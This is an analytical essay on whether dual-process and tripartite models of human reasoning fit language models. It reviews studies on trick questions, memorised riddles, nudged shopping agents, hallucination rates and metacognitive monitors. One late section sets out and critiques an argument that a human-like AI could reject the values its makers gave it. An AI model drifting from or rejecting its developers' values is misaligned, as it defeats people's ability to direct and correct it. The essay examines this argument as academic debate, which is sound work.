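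If chain of thought is System 2, removing it should bring back the intuitive errors, but it mostly didn't. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the newer models have well-developed intuitions, like people with a lot of practice. They showed that davinci-003 could acquire something similar from solved examples in its prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on problems like the one about widgets from 2% to 92%. On problems like the bat and ball, accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples. All 50 of these problems can be solved by subtracting the known price from the total and halving the result: (1.10 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.05. A model that has learned this shortcut doesn't need algebra or have to override a wrong intuition.

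This explanation is plausible, and it matches the last zone of Stanovich's continuum, where a rule has become automatic. But if an immediate lure counts as System 1 and an immediate correct answer counts as well-trained System 1, the mapping no longer predicts which answer a model will give.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of the lure and the correct answer at many points during the training of OLMo3, an open model. They used 200 variants of each problem and no written reasoning. On the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems, the version with 7 billion parameters mostly favored the lure, while the version with 32 billion switched back and forth between the two answers as training went on. Wen and colleagues call the lure System 1 and the correct answer System 2, but the model produced both in the same way, through the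 same layers, so the answer alone is not enough to identify the kind of processing behind it.

Current models can do better still. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, which its developer describes as a general "System One" model. Jev receives a list of options and returns a probability for each in a single call, with no reasoning text. It chose the correct answer on 99% of Hagendorff's 150 problems when given four options for each. It also got 96% right on control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it wasn't just avoiding tempting answers. However, the people in the 2023 study had no list of options, and checking four answers is easier than finding one.

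### How well the human methods carry over

Telling a model to answer briefly is the closest equivalent to giving a person a deadline, but a deadline may stop a person halfway through a calculation, whereas each forward pass of a model still runs through all its layers. Short answers may also be an unnatural format for models trained to reason at length. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions this as a reason why its estimate of what models can do without written reasoning (tasks that take people about three minutes) may be too low.

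A researcher can apply the two-response design to a model by making it answer at once, then letting it reason and answer again. Hagendorff's figures already allow a rough version of this test. If ChatGPT-4 was right on 95% of problems with reasoning and 88% without, it must have been right both ways on at least 88 + 95 − 100 = 83% of them. It could therefore solve without reasoning at least 87% (83/95) of the problems it solved with reasoning. The corresponding figures for people in Bago and De Neys's experiments were 75% and 88%.

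ChatGPT-4 gave the two sets of answers in separate conversations, however, so it had no first answer to correct when it reasoned. In a single conversation, the first answer becomes part of the model's input and may lead it to justify that answer. Researchers could measure this effect by deleting the first answer before the model reasons, which they can't do with a person's memory.

To look for conflict detection, they can compare the bat-and-ball problem with a control version in which the bat simply costs $1.00, so that 10 cents is correct. For each version, they compute

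*S* = log (*p*(10 cents) / *p*(5 cents)).

Suppose the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 on the control version, and 0.80 and 0.20 on the real problem. *S* then falls from 4.6 to 1.4. The lure is still the more probable answer, but by a smaller margin, much as people who choose a lure are less confident than usual. Any change of wording may shift the probabilities a little, so the experiment also needs rewordings that leave the answer the same.

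Leibo and colleagues would count two strong candidate answers as a conflict. But doubt can make a person think again, whereas the 20% probability the model gives "5 cents" needn't affect what it does next. That probability might only reflect how often the famous answer appears in the training data.

A model's stated confidence is not a very good guide to whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found their confidence ratings too optimistic. The models' ratings of how much effort a task had taken were usually at least as good at predicting failure. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied readouts of models' internal states that seem to detect whether an answer is correct. When a model confidently misjudged answers, these readouts often ranked a wrong answer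 it endorsed above a right one it rejected. A signal that looks like hidden knowledge of the right answer may therefore only track the model's own verdict.

Memory load is the hardest method to carry over to language models. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) inserted sums between the words of sentences. Some of the sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". People under memory load tend to read such a sentence as if it had the plausible meaning. The researchers told models either to ignore the sums or to solve them before answering a question about the sentence.

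GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread more of the implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, for most of the grammatical forms tested. Four other models, including GPT-4.1, did about equally badly in both conditions, so the extra text alone was enough to confuse them. A person has to remember the sentence while adding, but the whole sentence remains in a model's input while it solves the sums, so even the first result doesn't quite show the effect of a memory load. Disrupting the J-space or altering the written working is closer to a human memory load, because it interferes with the intermediate results.

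### Famous problems

A model may also have memorized the answer to a trick question. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, as expected after a three-day stay.

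Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle, some models could continue nearly half of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to get the altered version wrong.

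The altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which somewhat encourages a clever answer. But people saw the same wording and mostly answered literally, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well on most of the altered versions, so not all models share the weakness.

For these models, the tempting wrong answer was a clever one, when the obvious answer was correct. Psychologists base such lures on human habits, but a model's habits depend on its training data. A model can therefore answer every item of the Cognitive Reflection Test correctly and still be easy to trick with a lure designed for it.

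New wording reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have trained on enough similar problems to answer theirs from memory. Their problems have also been public since 2023, so Jev's 99% is less impressive than it would have been then.

### Style mistaken for process

Ziabari and colleagues trained small models on either intuitive or analytical answers. Cognitive scientists wrote the first examples, which covered ten mental shortcuts, and revised about a fifth of the answers that GPT-4o generated from them. The researchers tested the trained models on 13 benchmarks: six on arithmetic, two on symbolic puzzles and five on common sense. Here are some results for Llama-3-8B with one of the two training methods.

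| Benchmark | Original model | Intuitive style | Analytical style |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| One-equation problems (SingleEq) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| Following coin flips | 94.2% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Questions that combine everyday facts (StrategyQA) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 71.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |

The analytical style scored higher on all the arithmetic benchmarks and the intuitive style on all the common-sense ones. But the intuitive style barely improved on the original model. It led on common sense mainly because the analytical style made the model worse, and it is debatable whether some of the analytical model's answers were wrong. When Ziabari and colleagues asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, the analytical model chose "encourage quiet behavior", but the benchmark's answer was "tell a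 story".

They also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles and found that accuracy changed smoothly with the mixture. They take this as support for a spectrum of reasoning rather than two separate kinds. It isn't strong support. If a share *m* of a model's answers were purely analytical and the rest purely intuitive, its average accuracy would be

*m* × (analytical accuracy) + (1 − *m*) × (intuitive accuracy),

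which also changes smoothly as *m* rises. And since the training rewarded a way of writing, the models may have learned to sound intuitive or analytical without computing their answers in different ways. The analytical models used more hedging words, for instance, which is what one would expect from either explanation.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, compared stored knowledge instead of answers. They built networks of words for people and for two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The network representing System 1 linked each word to the words it brings to mind, such as "doctor" to "hospital". Two networks represented System 2. One linked words to their dictionary definitions, and the other linked them to related categories, such as "doctor" to "neurologist". The three human networks clearly differed in structure.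 In the models, the networks of associations and categories overlapped so much that the researchers could merge them with little loss.

They also simulated how strongly words such as "woman" and "man" activate 172 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer". In the human networks, gender bias was lower in definitions and categories than in associations. The models had no consistent pattern.

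The study is less of a comparison between people and models than it sounds. The human associations came from thousands of volunteers, but the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database. The models had to write their own entries when prompted, and some of these were poor. When asked for the opposite of "chair", they tended to offer something like "table" when they should have left the entry blank. People given the same prompt might do that too. More importantly, a network of words shows what someone knows, and neither the people nor the models had to solve a problem quickly or slowly.

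### More tokens or another kind of processing

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) treated the lowest setting as System 1 and the highest as System 2 in agents that shop on a website. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models, with reasoning either off or high. Each agent bought six groceries, choosing between two products for each.

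Halimeh and colleagues gave some agents a *default nudge*, in which one product was already selected. They class this nudge as Type 1 because people tend to go along with it without thinking. Other agents saw a *social nudge*, a label that marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers class this nudge as Type 2 because people have to consider it. They balanced the products so that agents would choose the nudged one half the time if nudges had no effect.

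| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Default nudge | 92% | 86% |
| Social nudge | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the default nudge and slightly strengthened the social nudge, as the researchers had predicted from dual-process theory. But the effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer affected its choices. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini followed the social nudge 99% of the time, up from 91%.

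A simpler explanation doesn't need two kinds of processing. Customer satisfaction is evidence of a tomato's quality and a ticked box is not, so any process that gets better at using relevant information as it runs for longer would rely less on the box and more on the rating. It's also odd to treat following the rating as a bias, since a sensible shopper who knew nothing else would do the same.

To check that high reasoning resembles System 2, Halimeh and colleagues had the same models count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% with high reasoning. This shows that more reasoning helps with a task people do deliberately, but not whether the extra tokens add a different kind of processing or more of the same.

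### An experiment that could tell the difference

The games that Yang and colleagues gave Jev could provide a better test. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of three options, and a table gives their payoffs. In one game, option B pays Row 54, 2 or 83 depending on Column's choice, while option C pays 86, 85 or 62. C has the higher average, but Column does best with the third option whatever Row chooses, so a rational Column will choose it. Row should therefore choose B, which then pays 83, compared with 62 for C.

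In games like this, where the option with the best average is wrong, Jev usually chose that option and was right only 33% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told it what Column would do, it was right 98% of the time. In a separate call, Jev correctly predicted Column's choice in 90% of games, and when the researchers added that prediction to the input, accuracy in the misleading games rose to 94%. Jev could therefore make the prediction and use one it was given, but it usually couldn't do both in one call.

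This suggests that having the intermediate result available matters in itself. But two calls also involve twice as much computation as one, so the result doesn't rule out a single process that needed to run for longer. The following experiment, on a model that can write out its reasoning, would separate the two explanations:

1. Generate several hundred new games with random payoffs in which the best average is wrong against a rational opponent. Random numbers leave no famous answers to remember.
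2. Write two versions of each game that differ in one sentence. In the *random version*, Column chooses at random, so the best average is correct. In the *rational version*, Row first has to work out what Column will do. Use tables large enough that the random version isn't too easy.
3. Before the model answers, give it either meaningless filler or a limited amount of its own written working.
4. Adjust the amounts until filler and working produce the same accuracy on the random version.
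5. Compare their accuracy on the rational version.

The fourth step controls for the amount of computation. Suppose accuracy on both versions depends only on the amount of useful computation, *q*, and rises with it. Accuracy is then *f*(*q*) on the random version and *g*(*q*) on the rational one. If filler and working give the same *f*(*q*), they must involve the same *q*, so they must also give the same *g*(*q*), even if one version is much harder than the other. A clear difference between filler and working on the rational version would therefore rule out the explanation that a single process merely runs for longer.

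A second intervention would locate any division. During answers that follow filler, researchers could suppress the internal pattern that represents Column's choice, as Anthropic's researchers did with other intermediate results. The three views make different predictions:

| View | Filler and working on the rational version | Suppressing the internal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One process that runs for longer | Equal accuracy | Any loss affects both versions, as a lower *q* would |
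| The popular mapping | Filler leaves the model choosing the best average, and working corrects it | Little effect on either version |
| A working memory inside the forward pass | Filler may be enough for a correct answer | The model goes back to the best average on the rational version and does about as well as before on the random one |

Researchers would also have to check that the model uses its written working. If they change "Column will choose the third option" to "the first" in that working, the model should switch to Row's best reply to the first option. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the working, and researchers couldn't learn anything about intermediate results by comparing it with filler.

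Type 2 processing also requires cognitive decoupling, and testing for this takes one more pair of questions. The experimenter states that Column will choose the third option, then asks what Row should do if Column were to choose the first, and then what Row should do in the actual game. In the example above, the correct answer is C under the supposition and B in the actual game. A model that has kept the supposition separate from the facts will answer both questions correctly, while one that treats the supposition as another fact will tend to answer C twice.

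## Whether language models have anything like a reflective level

The popular analogy has only two categories, while Stanovich's model has three levels, so the analogy leaves out the reflective mind. In people, this level covers at least four things: noticing that an answer needs checking, fitting confidence to the evidence, seeking other views, and evaluating one's own goals. A language model might do some of these and not others, so it's best to look for each one separately.

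### Starting to reason

Something outside a language model often determines whether it reasons at length. A user asks for step-by-step working, a developer picks an effort setting, or a *router* sends each question to a fast model or a slow one. Byrd notes in *Upon Reflection, Ep. 16* that companies such as OpenAI automated the choice between fast and slow models in late 2025. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), many reasoning models apply a long thinking process to every query, so there is no choice to make.

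Running a benchmark at maximum effort is like giving an intelligence test whose instructions tell people to think hard. It measures a model's optimal performance, but can't show whether the model would have started reasoning unasked. A router does respond to the question, but if it is a separate program, the disposition to reason belongs to the product and not to the language model, since the company could change that disposition by replacing the router.

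When a model learns for itself when to reason, the tendency is in its weights. Two equally capable models can then differ in it, as two equally intelligent people can. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for such a tendency in nine pairs of models. Each pair had a base model and a version of it with further training in reasoning. They proceeded in three steps:

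1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal state that made the base model do the same thing.
3. They let the base model write the answers, and used signals from inside the reasoning model to determine when to push it in which direction.

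For models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in maths performance between the base and reasoning models. If the base model got 40% right and the reasoning model 80%, the hybrid would get about 70%. The hybrid needed a push on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned by imitating another model's chains, it closed about 11% of the gap.

So reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to use abilities they already had. In the tripartite model's terms, it raised the chance of starting an override more than the chance of completing one, whereas imitation supplied new mindware. But the hybrid consulted the finished reasoning model at every token, and knowing which line to check may take considerable mathematical understanding. Some of the apparent improvement in timing could therefore be an improvement in mathematical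 competence.

### Noticing that an answer needs checking

A model can check its answer routinely, without any sign that something is wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer on five sets of maths problems. This later text mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely corrected it. Models that reflected more were more accurate, but mainly because their first answers were better.

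If most first answers are right, most genuine checks will confirm them, so frequent confirmation isn't strong evidence against a reflective level. The more important question is whether models check more often, or at greater length, after wrong answers than after right ones, and a count of confirmations doesn't measure that.

Asking a model to reflect can help more. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models attempted an open-ended task and then tried again after reflecting, and their average pass rate rose from 23% to 45%. But they often repeated the same kind of failure, and reasoning models such as o3 did no better than ordinary ones such as Llama 3.3 70B, before or after reflecting. Scores varied so much between sessions that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, its results give no sign that training a model to reason at length on problems with checkable answers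 also makes it good at spotting its own mistakes elsewhere.

### Fitting confidence to evidence

The best figures on this function come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models have no search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The *hallucination rate* is

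*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number that are only partly right, and *a* the number of questions the model declined. In other words, it is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer.

At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 both in overall ability and in the share of these questions it got right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The published figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

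| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 knew the most of these three and also guessed wrongly the most. The rate of wrong guesses doesn't consistently rise or fall as models improve. It rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for the more capable Carbon, and from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had earlier fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

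This looks like the human finding that people of equal intelligence differ in how rationally they think. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that model and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on the firm's index of overall intelligence, though one guesses about twelve times as often as the other. The match is imperfect because the index includes the factual test. Argon owed its score partly to fewer hallucinations, so GPT-6 Astra was probably ahead on the rest. Jackson and colleagues avoided this problem because the index they used in 2025 left out the factual test. They too found that overall intelligence didn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

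A second test points the same way, though with much weaker models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the things they were asked about, but Llama made something up in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%. Llama declined far more often. (Declining can go too far. GPT-5-Mini declined half the questions.)

So willingness to guess does vary separately from ability in language models. It's much less clear that *epistemic regulation*, the fitting of belief to evidence, also does. The hallucination rate combines how sure a model is with how sure it has to be before it answers, and psychologists measure these separately. Suppose two models are 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, so their confidence fits the evidence perfectly. The first answers whenever it is more than half sure, so it answers every question, gets 40% wrong,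 and has a hallucination rate of 100%. The second needs to be 70% sure, so it declines every question and has a rate of zero.

The first model's guessing isn't reckless under the test's scoring, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. Despite its frequent guessing, Opus 5.5 scored 48 overall, slightly more than Argon's 46.

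Declining is also an imperfect sign of good judgement. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist, and in a hand check of 64 responses that correctly declined to answer, 17% contained some other invention. Models can also decline because they were instructed to. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from ever answering when they should have declined. But an instruction doesn't make all models equally cautious. The models in Artificial Analysis' test were also told to decline when unsure, and their rates still ranged from 4% to 92%.

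Results from a handful of models on one test can't settle whether a separate trait exists. Companies choose what to reward in training, and Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and others, who attribute persistent guessing to benchmarks that reward it. A low rate of guessing could therefore reflect only training on factual questions. To show a general disposition, researchers would need to give many models several tests, such as declining to answer, revising an estimate after new evidence, and judging the strength of an argument. Scores on these tests would have to correlate among models of similar ability. Models from one company also share data and methods, so five of them provide less independent evidence than five people would.

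Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, draws a similar contrast from everyday use and describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom. In this account, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it concerns interpreting the problem, which Stanovich counts as part of rational thinking.

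### Seeking other views

A chain of thought can contain objections and alternatives, but the same weights produce the answer, the objection and the judgment of whether the objection is right. We would expect the repeated failures in *Illusions of reflection* if a model reviewing its answer overlooks the same things it overlooked when writing it.

People have this problem too. In the interview with Beautiful Minds, Stanovich says that science works because investigators with different biases check one another, not because individual scientists are unusually objective. The checking fails when everyone has the same bias. By that reasoning, asking a model or a second copy of it to criticise its own answer should help less than asking a model with different training, a person, or a program such as Lean that can't be persuaded. It also makes it doubtful that seeking other views should be a property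 of a single mind, and Stanovich's own remedy for myside bias is better institutions.

### Evaluating goals

Everything so far takes the goal as given, whether it is a correct answer or a high score. Stanovich thinks people can also judge their goals. The philosopher Charles Taylor called this *strong evaluation*, in which a person asks whether a desire is worth having and not just how strong it is. In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich connects it with the argument of an earlier book, *The Robot's Rebellion*. Genes and *memes* (ideas that spread because they are good at spreading) can give people goals that serve the genes and memes themselves. People must be able to criticise their existing goals to pursue goals of their own.

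Stanovich also discusses a 2024 paper by the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*, which applies this idea to AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human-like intelligence requires strong evaluation.
2. Anything capable of strong evaluation can make *existential choices*, which change what it most deeply values.
3. The values it holds after such a choice may differ from those it held before.
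4. So an AI with truly human-like intelligence will always carry a risk of moving away from the values its makers gave it.

In *Existentialist Risk*, an interview with the two, Blackman presents their conclusion more strongly, as the claim that we cannot align an artificial general intelligence with our values, because the intellect that makes it general also gives it the freedom to reject those values.

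The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The premise is plausible if "human-like" means having the whole range of human capacities, but then the argument doesn't apply to a system that lacks this one and is still better than people at mathematics and programming. If "human-like" only means as capable as a person, the premise looks doubtful, because recent models have proved famous conjectures while working towards a goal somebody else set. The stronger conclusion also needs more than the ability to choose, since most people could in principle give up their deepest values but don't.

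Whether any current model evaluates its goals is hard to test. A model can easily write a critique of its instructions, since its training data contains many examples of people criticising theirs. Better evidence would be a critique that changed the model's later behaviour in new situations, when nobody had asked for the critique or rewarded the change. Even then, the model might be applying some other value it acquired in training. People also judge their goals by standards they mostly got from elsewhere, so this wouldn't distinguish the model from them.

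### Systems with an explicit monitor

Some researchers have tried to build the third level separately. The 2021 paper *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* proposed an architecture called SOFAI (for "slow and fast AI"), in which a metacognitive monitor sits above fast and slow solvers. It works like this:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience and says how confident it is.
2. The monitor makes a rough check, which starts automatically. It accepts the answer if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake.
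3. Otherwise it makes a more careful check, using records of how well each solver has done on the task before. It runs the slow solver only if the expected gain is greater than the cost.

If *R*₁ is the expected reward for the fast answer, *c* the confidence in it, *R*₂ the expected reward from the slow solver and *C* the cost of running it, the slow solver runs when

*R*₂ − *cR*₁ > *C*.

With *R*₁ = 10, *R*₂ = 9 and *C* = 2, a confidence of 0.6 gives a gain of 3, so the slow solver runs. A confidence of 0.8 gives a gain of 1, so the system keeps the fast answer.

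The rough check starts automatically, so the design avoids the regress about what triggers reflection. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) used the same two-stage monitor in a planning program. But the monitor depends heavily on *c*. A fast solver that gives 95% confidence to a wrong answer will never trigger the slow one, just as people who feel strongly that 10 cents is right stop there. A monitor attached to a language model that guesses freely would need another way to detect likely errors, such as those records of past performance.

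A 2025 successor, *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Earlier versions mostly chose one solver for each problem, but this one lets the two work together over several rounds. More elaborate control isn't always better, though. *ReFlect* (2026) describes a system that tracked a model's assumptions, returned to earlier checkpoints when an assumption failed, and switched between ways of working. The result with a 70-billion-parameter model was negative, and the researchers replaced most of the system with simple fixed rules and tools in the version they evaluated in full.

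In a 2025 paper, "Strategic Reflectivism in Intelligent Systems", Byrd argues that one key to intelligence in both people and machines is switching between intuitive and reflective thinking according to the system's goals. This is a better account of good thinking than "reflect more", given how often extra deliberation achieves nothing, but it is a modest one because a router could satisfy it. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a more demanding standard. It distinguishes deliberation, which works out a decision, from reflection, a higher-level process that puts the deliberating agent in context. SOFAI's monitor weighs rewards against costs but does not evaluate whether they are the right rewards. It therefore covers the first function of the reflective mind, relies on the second, and leaves out the fourth.

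### Trained habits or a separate level

The opposing view is that a language model needs no third level, because checking, doubting and declining are habits that training gives to one network. The hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues fit this view well, since most of what reinforcement learning added was a signal for when to use existing abilities. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for reflection as a direction in a model's internal state, and found it easier to suppress than to induce. If a researcher can reduce reflection by adjusting a few numbers inside the network, reflection looks more like an adjustable property of that network than a separate level overseeing it.

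The same dispute arises about people. A person's threshold for accepting an answer could count as a mere setting, or as a level because it determines whether the person deliberates. The timing signal in a reasoning model could be classified either way too. We know how many networks a model has, which we do not know for people, but this does not resolve the disagreement, because a single network can contain a hierarchy of control.

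If a single mechanism governed all the reflective functions, training that improved one should tend to improve the others. So far the functions look fairly independent. The reasoning models in *Illusions of reflection* were no better than ordinary ones at revising their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its less capable predecessor. The present evidence suggests that a language model has several partial substitutes for a reflective mind, some in its weights and some in the software around it. There is least evidence of a substitute for the evaluation of goals.
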